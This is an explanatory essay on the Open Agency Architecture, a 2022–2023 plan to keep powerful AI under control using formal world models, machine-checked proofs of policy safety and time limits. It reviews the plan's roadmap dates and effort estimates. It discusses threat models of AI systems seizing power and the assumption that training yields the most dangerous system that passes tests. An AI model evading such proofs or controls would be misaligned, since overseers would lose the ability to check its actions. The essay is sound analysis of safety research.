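# The Open Agency Architecture's Roadmap of 2022–2023: Its Schedule, Effort and Cost Estimates

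## What the Open Agency Architecture was and what had to be built

The Open Agency Architecture (OAA) was a plan for building very powerful AI without losing control of it. David Dalrymple, a software engineer who writes online as "davidad", published it in December 2022 and developed it through 2023, partly with others. People and AI systems would write a mathematical description of the world, another AI would use that description to search for a course of action, and nobody would act on the result until a computer had proved that it stayed within agreed safety limits. Nobody had built such a system, but Dalrymple and his collaborators published figures and remarks about how long the work would take, how many people it would need and what it would cost. These are spread over several posts with different purposes, and the figures are hard to interpret without knowing what had to be built.

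Dalrymple was a research fellow at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute from 2021 to 2023, according to his CV. In 2023 he moved to the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which later funded a successor to the plan. Before joining ARIA, he had also co-invented the cryptocurrency Filecoin and worked as a senior engineer at Twitter, according to ARIA's programme page, *Safeguarded AI*.

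### The problem

Dalrymple stated the problem on 15 December 2022 in *AI Neorealism: a threat model & success criterion for existential safety*. He asked for the best strategy for building an AI system that helps to end the "acute risk period" ethically, without introducing catastrophic risks worse than the status quo. The acute risk period is the time when someone could cause a global catastrophe by building unsafe AI. He had in mind people misusing an AI, AIs seizing power for themselves, and slower routes to catastrophe, such as AI systems acquiring nearly all means of production through transactions that each look innocent.

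Dalrymple wanted a system that would hold off catastrophe while people worked on something better. He was not asking for an AI that shares human values, or one that humanity could defer to for ever. Five days later, the proposal itself, *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, described the plan as a compromise, "motivated by short timelines and insufficient theoretical progress" on the larger problem of building such an AI. (Transformative AI is AI powerful enough to change the world on the scale of the industrial revolution.)

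The most demanding part of the plan was the formal world model, a description of how the world behaves, in a language that people can review and a computer can reason about. The plan needed this model because of how Dalrymple treated training. Many different AI systems could score equally well in training and still behave differently elsewhere, and he assumed, as a deliberate near-worst case, that training produces the most dangerous of them. Good test results would then be little evidence of safety, because the dangerous system passes the same tests. Showing that a system is safe would take a proof that covers every situation it could meet, and such a proof needs a precise statement of what those situations are. The world model was meant to provide that statement.

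### The construction, with an electricity grid as the example

Dalrymple and Owen Lynch (2023), in *Towards a Research Program on Compositional World-Modeling*, mention a case small enough to follow from start to finish, in which the operator of an electricity grid must decide when to switch power stations on and off and when to charge or discharge large stores of energy. The full plan covered far more of the world, but grids also appear as an early trial in *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment* (2023) by Gabin Kolly and Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, which is the most detailed explanation of the plan, and in the *Roadmap for a Collaborative Prototype of an Open Agency Architecture* (2023) by Turan, Collins and colleagues.

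Work starts with the "modellers", AI services that turn existing science into formal models. Kolly and Segerie describe them as language models close to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as broadly capable as a human mind. For the grid, a modeller would draft equations for transmission lines, turbines, demand at different prices, and the weather that drives wind and solar output. Engineers would check the draft. Dalrymple hoped that the AI would reduce their work to something like code review, while Kolly and Segerie describe humans verifying the model line by line. Other AI services would look for gaps by producing sequences of events that the model permits but that would astonish an expert, such as a battery gaining charge overnight with nothing connected to it. Version-control software, which programmers use to track changes, would record who had approved each piece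 and where the reviewers disagreed.

Formally, the world model has two parts. An observation function maps the state of the world to what the AI can observe. Here, it maps the true condition of every line and battery to the meter readings. A transition model maps a state and an action, such as starting a gas turbine, to the possible next states and their probabilities.

No single kind of mathematics fits all of this well. Voltage varies continuously, a circuit breaker is either open or closed, the weather is partly random, and a large customer's behaviour may have no known probability. Dalrymple and Lynch therefore wanted a meta-ontology, a common mathematical framework in which scientists could write models from different fields and scales and join them together. They looked for it in category theory, the branch of mathematics that studies how structures relate and combine. In June 2023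 they had a set of tests for a good framework and some conjectures. One conjecture was that a single framework could hold both equations with random jumps and the networks that statisticians use to reason about cause and effect. They called it speculative, and wrote that they did not yet know the precise type of mathematical object they would need.

The plan relied on infra-Bayesianism to handle uncertainty. Instead of assigning each event a single probability, as ordinary Bayesian reasoning does, infra-Bayesian reasoning keeps a set of probability distributions and plans for the worst one. Suppose the chance of a surge in demand tomorrow is somewhere between 1% and 10%, and nobody can narrow it down. Keeping a reserve station running costs 3 units whether or not the surge comes. Going without it costs nothing on a normal day and 50 units if the surge comes. At a best guess of 5.5%, going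 without costs 2.75 units on average, so an ordinary Bayesian planner would do that. At 10% it costs 5 on average, so the infra-Bayesian planner keeps the reserve. Dalrymple noted that he mostly meant the simpler core of the theory, "credal sets" (closed convex sets of distributions), and that its more ambitious extensions would probably make a stopgap AI less safe. The theory was still a weak basis for the plan in 2023. Kolly and Segerie knew of no infra-Bayesian simulation of any size, and they report the view of Vanessa Kosoy, one of the theory's originators, that only three people in the world fully understood the series of posts that sets it out.

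Stakeholders would then write their requirements in the language of the model, with help from AI services that Dalrymple called "elicitors". They might require that the grid's frequency stay within a certain band or that no hospital lose power. Most requirements would state what must not happen, and Dalrymple hoped to express many of them as limits on crossing boundaries, such as the boundary of a human body. Kolly and Segerie quote him as saying that the system could protect people from violence or pandemics but probably not from cancer, which takes place inside the boundary. The elicitors would also look for futures that meet every stated requirement but still leave people unhappy, such as one in which the grid never fails because most households can no longer afford to use it.

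Once the rules and prohibitions are written down, an AI trains inside the model by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a score, much as the program MuZero learned to play Go. The training produces a policy, a neural network that takes the history of readings and actions and returns the next action. A simulator would keep exposing it to the worst weather and equipment failures that the model allows.

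Next comes model checking, the automatic proof that a system, as modelled, satisfies a stated property or satisfies it with at least a stated probability. Write π for the policy, C for the set of probability distributions that the model allows, and ε for the highest risk the stakeholders will accept. The computer has to establish that

P(harm under π) ≤ ε for every P in C.

A very capable AI may guide the search for this proof. A much simpler program, which people have verified, checks the finished proof, so a bad guess by the AI wastes computing time but cannot get a false proof accepted.

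It was unclear whether anyone could do this at scale. A reader of Dalrymple's *A list of core AI safety problems and how I hope to solve them* (August 2023) objected that a realistic model would have far too many states and actions for existing tools. Dalrymple replied that a computer can group states and still obtain valid bounds in finite time, though the bounds may be too loose to justify trusting the policy. He did not expect existing methods to scale well either. He was counting on AI to speed up the search for proofs and on a good framework for world modelling, and he agreed that this framework was "the hard part". If he was right, the time the plan needed depended mainly on the world model.

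Several policies may pass the check. If one keeps bills low and another holds more power in reserve, households and hospitals will rank them differently. A solver would calculate what each policy is worth to each stakeholder and choose by Nash bargaining, which maximises the product of everyone's gains over what they would get without an agreement. Dalrymple used a lottery for the no-agreement case, which makes one randomly drawn stakeholder the dictator. Turan and colleagues mention that Dalrymple had already written code for the two-party case. The stakeholders would then review the winning policy and decide together whether to deploy it.

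Once deployed, the top-level policy would assign narrow tasks, such as balancing a single substation, to short-lived AI systems. Both the policy and these systems would get negative scores if they were still running after a set time. Kolly and Segerie suggest a limit of a week for the top-level policy and a minute for the narrow systems, after which people could change the model or the requirements and start again.

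### The four hypotheses

Dalrymple rested the plan on four hypotheses, which come to this in plain words:

- Scientific sufficiency: people and AI can build a world model that is accurate enough to end the acute risk period and that human experts, between them, fully understand.
- Deontic sufficiency: people can write down a set of prohibitions that an AI is able to keep and that, if it keeps them, very probably leave humanity safe.
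- Model-checking feasibility: a computer can prove strong limits on how a trained policy behaves in the model, and can do so soon enough for the main AI developers to prefer this route.
- Time-bounded optimisation: developers can train capable AI systems to work within a time limit without locking in their effects beyond it.

He was "pretty confident" of the fourth and called the first more speculative than what systems like MuZero had already shown. Kolly and Segerie write that progress on the third had been fast, with the best methods able to verify networks of about a hundred neurons in 2017 and a million in 2022. They add that model checking for AIs trained by reinforcement learning still worked only in simple environments, and they did not know whether it could scale up within a few years.

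Dalrymple argued that if any hypothesis failed, it would fail visibly before deployment, making the attempt a flop rather than a catastrophe. That is a fair point about the danger of the system itself, but a flop would still use up years in which other developers kept making progress. Only the third of the four hypotheses includes a time condition. In July 2023 Dalrymple also proposed rules for very large training runs, with inspectors monitoring every run above one size and a default ban on runs above a larger one. Such rules could have given the plan more time.

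Some durations in these texts refer to how long a finished system would run, not how long it would take to build. Dalrymple wrote that the founding coalition might set the time limit of the top-level policy to "some number of decades". Kolly and Segerie report that he was optimistic about finding prohibitions that would keep people safe for a few weeks, until a better solution turned up.

### The documents and the name

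Seven documents from December 2022 to August 2023 carry the estimates or bear on them.

| Date | Document | Written by | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 December 2022 | *AI Neorealism* | Dalrymple | Threat model and criterion of success |
| 20 December 2022 | The OAA proposal | Dalrymple | Self-described early draft |
| 19 April 2023 | Kolly and Segerie | Kolly and Segerie; much of the annex by Dalrymple | Explanation that Dalrymple proofread, with a four-stage roadmap in the annex |
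| 10 May 2023 | Turan and colleagues | Turan, Collins, Dalrymple and Segerie | Work plan of the AI Objectives Institute, a non-profit, for a small prototype in nine sub-projects |
| 15 June 2023 | Dalrymple and Lynch | Dalrymple and Lynch | Research programme for the meta-ontology |
| July 2023 | Rules for very large training runs | Dalrymple | Policy proposal |
| August 2023 | *A list of core AI safety problems* | Dalrymple | Short summary of answers to thirteen problems |

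Dalrymple presented the December proposal as probably worth the reader's time, but not as clear or complete. He gave no dates in it for building any part of the architecture. The dated roadmap comes from the annex to Kolly and Segerie's April 2023 post, and they say they only lightly edited that annex. Its dates therefore have much of Dalrymple's authority behind them, while the criticisms and hopes in the body of the post are Kolly and Segerie's.

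The name came from Eric Drexler, who was also at Oxford. In *The Open Agency Model*, Drexler argues for picturing advanced AI as an organisation rather than as one agent that both plans and acts. In this organisation, some AI systems propose plans, others criticise them, and others carry out limited tasks with budgets and deadlines. His post seems to have appeared in February 2023, two months after the plan that borrowed the name, and it requires neither a formal world model nor proofs. The two are easy to confuse. Chipmonk, Leventov and niplav, in *Open Agency Architecture*, a reference entry on the AI Alignment Forum, credit the architecture to Dalrymple and Drexler "among others", but the estimates of time and cost come from Dalrymple's version.

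Dalrymple stopped using "OAA" as a proper noun in March 2024. He added a note to the proposal saying that Safeguarded AI, his programme thesis for ARIA, had made it largely outdated, although he still considered the new programme an open agency architecture in the general sense. Nora Ammann's *Safeguarded AI: Programme Thesis v2.0* (May 2026) keeps the meta-ontology, the proof certificates and the bargaining among stakeholders. But she has turned the programme towards verified software and infrastructure, because a timely international agreement to deploy powerful AI only with such proofs had come to look less likely.

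## The roadmap's dates and what became of them

The annex to Kolly and Segerie's April 2023 post contains a short, dated schedule. Its four stages run from research projects in the summer of 2023 to an international consortium by 2029, and each has one or two dates, a one-line summary and some notes on what it would take. Segerie later called the schedule "his roadmap", meaning Dalrymple's, and said that he and Kolly had drawn it out in conversation. Parts of it read like meeting notes, such as "You need to get introductions to the CEOs."

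### Targets, deadlines and forecasts

Readers can easily mistake the dates in this schedule for forecasts. A target is the date a project aims for, a deadline is the last date at which success still helps, and a forecast is the date the forecaster expects it to succeed. These dates can be far apart. A grid operator might aim to finish a new power line by June, need it before demand peaks in December, and privately expect it the following March because such work usually runs late. Someone who saw only the June date would not know that the operator expected to miss the peak.

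| Date | What was to happen | Kind of date |
|---|---|---|
| July to September 2023 | Stage 1: academic work and proof-of-concept experiments | Target |
| October to December 2023 | Stage 2: first projects inside AI companies | Target |
| 2024 | Start of talks and planning for the consortium | Target |
| Late 2024 or 2025 | Stage 3: a formal arrangement in which AI companies agree to invest more in the OAA | Target |
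| 2028 | Latest date for Stage 3 | Deadline |
| 2029 | Stage 4: an international consortium to build the OAA | Deadline, set for a political reason |

The schedule opens with the condition that "things play out as fast as possible", so its dates are best cases rather than forecasts. Under that condition, a job that could take anywhere from three months to three years would be listed as three months. Dalrymple gave no slower case and no probabilities, so the dates don't show how likely he thought he was to meet them. Stage 1 was due to start about ten weeks after the post appeared.

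The 2028 date is a deadline in the annex: "We need to get to Stage 3 no later than 2028." Dalrymple gave no reason for that year. It may follow from the 2029 date, since companies have to agree to invest before they can build anything together. He allowed the company agreement, which he called "the critical thing", to slip by three years, from the end of 2025 to the end of 2028. The research projects and the first company projects have no deadlines of their own.

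He did give a reason for 2029. The consortium should exist by then so that the plan would not "feel like a slowdown to capabilities accelerationists", the people who want AI to advance as fast as possible. The date therefore depends on how long they would be willing to wait, and he did not connect it to how long the mathematics or the modelling would take. Presumably he thought that if a joint project started by 2029, they would not have to wait much longer than they already expected to. He also wrote that the plan should "credibly" reach this stage by 2029, which suggests that they had to believe in the date when deciding whether to support the plan. It would have been hard to persuade them. Kolly and Segerie thought the major companies would have to stop building larger models for at least a year, which would feel like a slowdown whenever it began.

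The schedule also has no completion date. Stage 4 is titled "International consortium to build OAA", so 2029 is when the partners would begin the main work of joint construction, not when Dalrymple planned to have safe transformative AI. The annex gives no date for a finished world model, for the first proof about a policy trained inside it, or for deployment.

The running times suggested for a finished system, from a minute to some decades, also don't indicate when it could be built. Dalrymple wanted the founding coalition to weigh the harm of locking in a policy's effects for decades against the time researchers would need to solve alignment more fully. Kolly and Segerie warned that relying on a partial solution for that long could be risky. A system that has to stay safe for thirty years would probably need a better world model than one that runs for a week, and so take longer to build,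 but neither post gives an estimate of how much longer.

### What each stage required

Stage 1 was a set of small research projects, several of them described as internships. Two would have trained language models to do work that formal verification specialists do by hand.

One of these jobs is guiding a model checker, a program that uses hand-written rules of thumb to make an enormous number of choices about what to examine next. Dalrymple proposed adding print statements to an existing tool such as Storm to record the choices its rules make, then running it on a wide range of test problems. Researchers would train a language model to imitate the recorded choices, replace the rules with the model, and train it further by reinforcement learning. A proof found after *t* steps would earn a reward of γ^*t*, for some γ a little below 1. This reward shrinks exponentially with time, so the model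 would learn to find proofs quickly.

The other job is writing formal models in PRISM, a language for describing systems that behave partly at random. Few English descriptions are paired with matching PRISM models, so the annex suggests that researchers have a language model describe existing formal models in English. They would then reverse the pairs and train the language model to translate English into PRISM.

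A third item was "Figure out the meta ontology theory", which is a much larger undertaking. The framework had to cover every combination of discrete and continuous time, state and space, with infra-Bayesian uncertainty throughout. The annex breaks this into three internship topics. In one of them, the starting point is a random process with a rule for moving one step ahead, say one hour, so that applying the rule *n* times moves it *n* hours. Dalrymple wanted a rule P(*t*) for every non-negative fraction *t*, such that

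P(*s* + *t*) = P(*s*) followed by P(*t*),

and he asked which theorems about one-step processes would still hold. Such rules do not always exist. Suppose a model tracks only whether a switch is on or off, and the switch flips every hour without fail. No half-hour rule, random or otherwise, produces that flip when applied twice.

The last item was a toy infra-Bayesian "Super Mario", after the video game, to be followed by a model of a smart electricity grid. The annex gives almost no detail on this item beyond the aim to try out infra-Bayesianism on a computer.

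A summer is a reasonable time for fine-tuning a language model, but it seems very unlikely that anyone could have settled the meta-ontology in one. In June 2023, two weeks before the summer quarter began, Dalrymple and Lynch were still describing their main ideas for it as conjectures. The annex could be read more mildly, because although its summary of Stage 1 is "Academic work done", its instruction is only to "experiment" with the internships, which could be done in three months without solving the problem.

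Stage 2, the first company projects, depended on those results. Dalrymple wanted to offer the companies specific projects that needed a lot of computing power and suited their strengths. He noted that even choosing the projects would take a lot of basic thinking. He left no gap between the two stages, so any delay in the research would delay the approach to the companies.

For Stage 3 the annex lists what Dalrymple would need before the companies could agree to anything:

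- a reputation with them for having a credible solution;
- well-regarded people inside the companies who were already working on the plan, which he marked as the hard part;
- a public position paper signed by "legendary names";
- introductions to the chief executives;
- a very clear request;
- a worked-out bargaining mechanism.

He expected the Stage 4 consortium to look more like the Apollo programme or the International Space Station than the Manhattan Project. He guessed that the techniques for different parts of the architecture matched the strengths of different AI companies, so a programme with many participants would suit the architecture better than a single team perfecting a single system.

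### The prototype roadmap of May 2023

Three weeks after the annex appeared, Turan and colleagues published the AI Objectives Institute's roadmap for a small prototype. It lists research problems and gives no dates, staffing or budget, though it is easy to confuse with the April schedule. The closest it comes to a date is a promise to try to use the architecture "soon" for decisions inside institutions, such as allocating funds or energy.

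| Part of the prototype | Projects |
|---|---|
| Setting out the options | 1. Have a language model turn a plain description of a decision into a formal set of options. 2. Fill in ready-made templates if that proves too complex. |
| Modelling the world | 3. Collect probabilities from experts through a conversation. 4. Turn expert feedback into small probabilistic programs. 5. Train and verify policies for decisions that recur, such as funding rounds. 6. Train language models to write PRISM. 7. Work out the mathematics of processes in continuous time. |
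| Learning what people want | 8. Ask the public which features of a decision matter to them, and how much. |
| Choosing | 9. Pick an outcome by Nash bargaining. |

The worked example is a participatory budget, in which residents decide how to spend public money. There is a finite set *X* of proposals and a total budget *b*. An option is any function *f* that gives each proposal an amount of zero or more, with

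Σ *f*(*i*) ≤ *b*, summed over every proposal *i* in *X*.

If the budget is £100 and the proposals are a park and a library, one option is to spend £60 on the park and £40 on the library, and another is to spend £50 on the park and nothing on the library. The team planned to show GPT-4 pairs of plain and formal descriptions of this kind and have it translate new ones. To represent the public's preferences, the system would suggest a numerical measure for each feature that people name. For fairness, it might use the Gini coefficient, the usual statistic for inequality, and let people adjust its weight with a slider.

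In the simplest version, the world model would be a council of experts who write down what they expect to happen under each policy, rather than a set of equations for the physical world. The team marked the continuous-time mathematics as unnecessary for the prototype but necessary for anything larger. They also left model checking, simulation and time-limited training to other projects.

Some of the work had started. PRISM's finite-state models require researchers to divide continuous quantities into a limited number of steps, and the number of states grows very quickly as quantities are added. Ten quantities with a hundred steps each give 10^20 states. Dalrymple and three others had spent a few days on ways of learning better divisions and had promising early results for small numbers of quantities.

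Turan and colleagues wanted a prototype partly to persuade companies to commit to the plan. They expected formal modelling and verification to slow AI development, and they wrote that some companies might take a riskier path unless all of them committed. They argued that someone had to show the plan was feasible before companies would commit. By that reasoning, a working prototype comes before Stage 3, although the April annex does not list one among that stage's needs.

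### The research projects and the missing prototype

Segerie reviewed his own post, probably around the beginning of 2025, and checked the roadmap stage by stage. He called the review an informal personal opinion and wrote that he was not the best person to give it. Overall, he judged the plan to be on track in its non-technical parts and off track in its technical ones. He also wrote that it was "probably not going to happen in time", which is the closest either he or his co-author came to a forecast about the schedule.

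He judged Stage 1 "not really accomplished". Nobody had built the language-model guide for solvers or the infra-Bayesian Super Mario, so nobody had moved on from the game to the smart grid. Training language models to write PRISM was "kind of already here", and he expected general progress in AI to complete it without special effort.

The meta-ontology had a target date of summer 2023 but was still in progress in May 2026, when that month's thesis by Nora Ammann, Dalrymple's successor as programme director, described it as an aim. The work involved far more people than the annex had provided for. By mid-2026 ARIA listed 22 projects on the theory, whereas the annex had listed three internship topics. ARIA wanted these projects to produce a single document, a "dissertation-length definition" of the languages for world models, specifications and proof certificates.

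The missing game drew more comment than anything else on the list, and nobody seemed sure what it was. One reader who had studied infra-Bayesianism for half a year under its co-originator Vanessa Kosoy wrote that they had no idea what an infra-Bayesian Super Mario could be, and that Kosoy could not guess either. Another supposed that it meant the whole architecture running inside a video game.

The world model would contain a set of possible ways the enemies could move, and a computer would have to prove that a strategy keeps Mario alive under all of them. If the set includes every conceivable movement, no strategy will pass. If it includes only one fixed pattern, a strategy may pass easily, but the proof won't apply if the enemies move differently. The set therefore has to be wide enough to include what really happens and narrow enough for a useful strategy to exist.

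A reader of Dalrymple's December 2022 proposal argued that if the approach worked at all, it should work in some minimal example where anyone could see what was going on. By the reader's account, Dalrymple agreed and said that such an example was on his list of things to demonstrate. When someone else called the plan far too ambitious, Dalrymple also agreed that researchers should start with much simpler worlds than our own.

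Segerie argued that if the game was simple to build, someone should have built it by then, and if it was not, the attempt would have exposed the difficulty. He thought that people at the AI Objectives Institute had tried something, but he knew of no public result. The lack of prototypes was his "number one concern", and it kept him from recommending this kind of research more strongly to policymakers. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who reviewed the plan beneath Kolly and Segerie's post, was more sceptical but made a similar complaint. As he understood it, most of the technical work had gone into mathematical foundations, and he wanted small prototypes that tested the main points of doubt. He expected them to fail and thought this was a reason to build them early.

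Segerie's argument overlooks the possibility that the game was feasible but nobody with the right skills had made it a priority. Some evidence supports this. Atlas Computing, a non-profit formed in October 2023 to build "scoped prototypes" around Dalrymple's programme, had two staff and nearly $1 million when it announced itself, and the much larger sums at ARIA went first to theory. The missing game is therefore weak evidence that the idea cannot work. It is much better evidence about the schedule, because Dalrymple had put the game in the first three months and nobody had built it about a year and a half later.

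In January 2025, ARIA's *Opportunity Seeds* (2025), a call for projects of up to £500,000 each, gave as an example a largely self-contained prototype of the Safeguarded AI workflow. Applicants could start from an existing small case and move to "incrementally more advanced environments (e.g. Atari games)". ARIA's page *Mathematics for Safe AI* lists the 15 funded projects, and none has a title that mentions a game. The closest may be a project at Oxford on a benchmark for safe planning and on reinforcement learning under logical constraints. Titles are weak evidence, though, and one of the teams may still produce a prototype that uses a game. Kosoy received a grant for her own research agenda, and Deger Turan, the first-named contributor to the May 2023 roadmap, received one for a project on automated calculations of risk at the forecasting organisation Metaculus.

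In the meantime, some groups have modelled small parts of the real world. According to ARIA, a team led by the start-up HASH interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built a library of mathematical models of the processes they described. The smart-grid project called for this kind of modelling. But the HASH models cover only one industry, and ARIA does not mention a trained policy that a computer has proved safe inside them, which a prototype of the whole architecture would have to include.

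### The companies

Segerie thought that ARIA had made Stage 2 pointless because Dalrymple, with a government programme behind him, no longer needed to start with small projects inside AI companies. That is right about the funding. But for Dalrymple, the hard part of Stage 3 was finding respected people inside the companies who were already working on the plan. Company projects were the obvious way to get these people, and a public grant to university mathematicians does not provide them.

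ARIA did not run an equivalent of its own either. It had planned to give £18 million to a non-profit to develop the machine-learning side of the work, and it funded a first round in which teams spent three and a half months preparing proposals. It cancelled the second round in November 2025, close to the application deadline. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview about the decision, Dalrymple said that he would more likely than not have selected no team. He now expected ordinary progress at the leading companies to supply many of the capabilities he had wanted to fund.

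Segerie was more generous about Stage 3. He wrote that the formal arrangement was "almost here", in the sense that Dalrymple had won millions through ARIA and published a multi-author manifesto, with the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio as the project's scientific director. The manifesto is presumably *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (May 2024), which Dalrymple co-wrote and ARIA lists among the works behind its programme. If so, Dalrymple had his "legendary names" several months before the target of late 2024, the best result in the schedule.

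Measured against the annex, however, "almost here" greatly overstates the progress. The stage called for AI companies to make a formal collective agreement to put more of their own resources into the plan. ARIA's money pays for research but places no obligation on the companies, which mattered because they were likely to build dangerous AI first. Segerie also counted the position paper as part of the arrangement, although it was listed among the things needed beforehand.

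The rest of the list had fared worse. In May 2026, ARIA still listed the bargaining mechanism among its open research challenges, especially for cases where people's preferences are only partly known. The clear request existed for a while in ARIA's original programme thesis, published in early 2024, which aimed to build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only through a "gatekeeper", a system that lets an AI's output through when it comes with a proof of safety. By 2026 the programme had turned to other goals.

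ARIA now hopes the companies will do something different from what Dalrymple wanted in 2023. In the November 2025 interview he said that the companies were eager for hard new tasks to train their next models on, and that ARIA would release its verification toolkit as open source so that they could use it. A company could use the toolkit to make its models better at formal reasoning and go on deploying them as before. That might well produce more secure software, but the company would not have to do anything in return. By December 2026 no AI company had publicly made the commitment that Stage 3 describes, and ARIA's programme page in November 2026 mentioned no such commitment.

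### The consortium and the dates still ahead

Planning for the consortium was supposed to begin in 2024. Whether it did depends on what counts as planning. The original ARIA thesis, published that year, called for agreement on gatekeepers, which at least gave an opening for talks about joint rules, but it did not set up a body to build the system together.

Segerie's review was already pessimistic about this stage. He wrote that international coordination had turned out to be "an even bigger bottleneck" than he had thought. He considered a "CERN for AI", a shared international laboratory like the physics centre near Geneva, hardly within the range of ideas that politicians would consider. He added that every plan of this kind had the same problem, so he did not hold it against Dalrymple's in particular.

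In 2026 ARIA reported a further setback. It had wanted to demonstrate a way of deploying AI with measured safety guarantees, as an alternative to offering everyone a general-purpose chat model. The plan made most sense if developers held back their most dangerous systems, because they would then need a safer way to offer them. ARIA wrote that frontier AI had advanced faster than it projected and that this had falsified the hypothesis "that high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available". Dual-use AI can serve both harmless and harmful purposes. A developer that has already released such a system has less reason to join a consortium to build a safer one. ARIA also dropped its planned second round of projects on physical systems such as energy networks, although the first-round projects could run to their scheduled end.

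In the November 2025 interview, Dalrymple's leading idea for the programme's turn towards verified software was a firewall to protect connections between power grids, water systems and air traffic control. A year later, ARIA was inviting teams to build security-critical programs with machine-checked proofs in eight-week cycles, while another group tried to break into them. The 2023 annex had already suggested, near its end under "Some other projects", that scaling up the production of formally verified software would be "a natural intermediary step". Dalrymple gave that step no date and no place in the four stages.

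The deadlines of 2028 and 2029 have not yet passed. To meet the first, AI companies would have to reach a formal agreement by the end of 2028. The ARIA programme is due to finish at the end of 2027, so an agreement in 2028 would need a different sponsor. Dalrymple has moved from director of the programme to technical advisor, and Ammann has raised the possibility of one more funding call before it ends, for applications of the verification tools.

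## How many years of formal world modelling were expected

Dalrymple gave no number of years for building the formal world model in the main writings of 2022 and 2023, which include the original proposal, the April 2023 annex and the June 2023 research programme with Owen Lynch. In November 2023, Dalrymple wrote only that such models would "eventually be possible" and that people should start on them at once, in a paper for ARIA titled *Mathematics and modelling are the keys we need to safely unlock transformative AI*.

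The only explicit figure comes from a later interview and covers more than world modelling. In *Alignment with Awakening*, a July 2026 episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Dalrymple recalled that when he wrote down the OAA in 2022, he had said it would take "5 to 10 years". He said many people had thought this absurdly short, and that Connor Leahy, who ran the AI safety company Conjecture, had expected 30 to 60 years.

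Dalrymple was recalling an estimate from four years earlier, and the transcript was made by software. The numbers are probably transcribed correctly, because he converted them to dates (2027 to 2032) in the same answer. He did not say where he had first given the estimate or how he had reached it.

If Dalrymple expected the whole plan to take five to ten years, he must have expected a good enough world model in less time than that, because an AI cannot train inside the model, and a computer cannot check the resulting policy, until that model exists. He did not say how much of the time modelling would take, so any more precise figure is a guess.

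In 2023, a reader took the April roadmap, which included a consortium by 2029, to imply about six years, but thought sixty years more likely. In June of that year, Dalrymple and Lynch wrote that their research programme "could supply decades of work across a large community".

| Figure | Whose | What it covers | Stated or inferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 10 years from 2022 | Dalrymple | The whole plan | Stated, from memory in 2026 |
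| 30 to 60 years | Leahy | The whole plan | Stated, as Dalrymple remembers it |
| About 6 years | A reader of the April 2023 roadmap | The time until 2029 | Inferred from the stage dates |
| Nearer 60 years | The same reader | The world model | Stated, as an intuition |
| Decades | Dalrymple and Lynch | Research on the mathematical framework | Stated, but about a field of research |
| Less than 5 to 10 years | Dalrymple | A sufficient world model | Inferred from the first row |

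Whether any of these estimates was reasonable depends on the work involved, which had four parts: the mathematical framework, the translation of existing science into it, the software for tracking changes, and human review.

### The mathematical framework

The framework, or meta-ontology, had to come first. Dalrymple and Lynch wanted it to cover sixteen kinds of model that scientists already use, from ordinary differential equations to the neural networks behind chatbots and image generators. A realistic problem may need several together. A model of a hydraulic machine combines the physics of solids and fluids, and an electronic circuit has terminals that connect it to things outside the model.

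Dalrymple and Lynch built on work by the mathematician David Jaz Myers on what he calls "dynamical systems doctrines". A doctrine specifies precisely what counts as a system, how to compare two systems, and how to join them. Dalrymple and Lynch then set out conjectures to serve as tests of progress.

Their first conjecture concerns equations of the form

d*X* = *b*(*X*) d*t* + σ(*X*) d*W* + d*J*.

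Suppose *X* is the price of electricity. Then *b* is its steady pull back towards the usual level, *W* is the small random jitter from minute to minute, and *J* is the sudden jump when a power station fails. Dalrymple and Lynch conjectured that some doctrine lets people connect such equations freely, so that the state of one sets the parameters of another. The wind speed in a weather model could then set *b* in the price model. Scientists could already do this for equations without the random terms.

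The second conjecture was that a doctrine can also handle actions and observations, in a way that includes the causal networks of the computer scientist Judea Pearl. A planner needs this to distinguish what would happen if someone forced a valve shut from what usually happens when the valve is shut. Dalrymple and Lynch found the conjecture plausible because a dynamical system already allows someone to fix one part of its state by hand and let the rest run on. Their third conjecture, the speculative one, was that a single doctrine could do both jobs.

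They had also made the task somewhat easier than the April annex suggested. They no longer expected one definition to fit every large system, and would accept several definitions with exact translations between them. They relaxed the annex's rule for combining time steps, so that a single long step only had to allow every outcome that two short steps allowed. The long step could therefore be vaguer, which gave modellers more freedom.

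Dalrymple and Lynch hoped that clever foundations would reduce the hardest analysis to a "(large) constant amount of work", which mathematicians would do once so that modellers never had to repeat it. They did not estimate how much work that would be. They sketched four approaches, including one based on algebras from quantum theory and one that would construct new kinds of mathematical space, and were unsure which would succeed.

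The first durations for pieces of the theory appear in ARIA's *Programme Discussion Report* (2024), which describes a two-day workshop in Birmingham that March. The organisers wanted each discussion group to agree on one problem that "one or a few students" could tackle in 3 to 24 months. The participants estimated that a more ambitious goal, working out a notion of time for systems whose description does not start with one, would take three additional person-years.

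Adding these figures together doesn't give an estimate for the framework, because the organisers were looking for problems of that size. A plan with many two-year problems can also depend on one that nobody knows how to start. ARIA planned to support 10 to 16 projects on the theory in the first year, which suggests the scale it had in mind.

The framework also determined when other work could begin. According to ARIA, every other technical part of the programme depended in some way on the definition of this language. Existing languages for digital twins (computer models updated to match a real machine or building) could not express or track probabilistic models of real systems, let alone proofs about the neural networks that control them. Researchers could practise on PRISM, as the annex proposed, but would then have to redo or convert their work.

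In the July 2026 interview, Dalrymple said that the thesis setting out the theory would run to several hundred pages and appear that September, and that useful tools should follow at the end of 2027. He considered this on schedule. But 2027 is also the early end of his estimate for the entire plan, and he now expects only the software for building world models by then, with the large model coming later.

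### Translating the science

The second part was to put existing scientific knowledge into the framework. Kolly and Segerie set the model's lower boundary at quantum chemistry, the physics of how electrons hold atoms and molecules together. They argued that the model could leave out anything more fundamental because a policy that had passed the check would be too cautious to interfere with exotic physics experiments. They still saw many scales above that boundary, each with its own theory, and did not know how much of the living world or human society the model would have to include.

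Replying to a comment on his December 2022 proposal, Dalrymple described world modelling as "mostly consolidating science that's already understood", along with repairing any gaps that a clever AI might exploit. He expected few such gaps. He thought superhuman ingenuity would be needed later, in the engineering stage, when an AI searches for a plan. He conceded that people would find it hard to write the formal model without AI.

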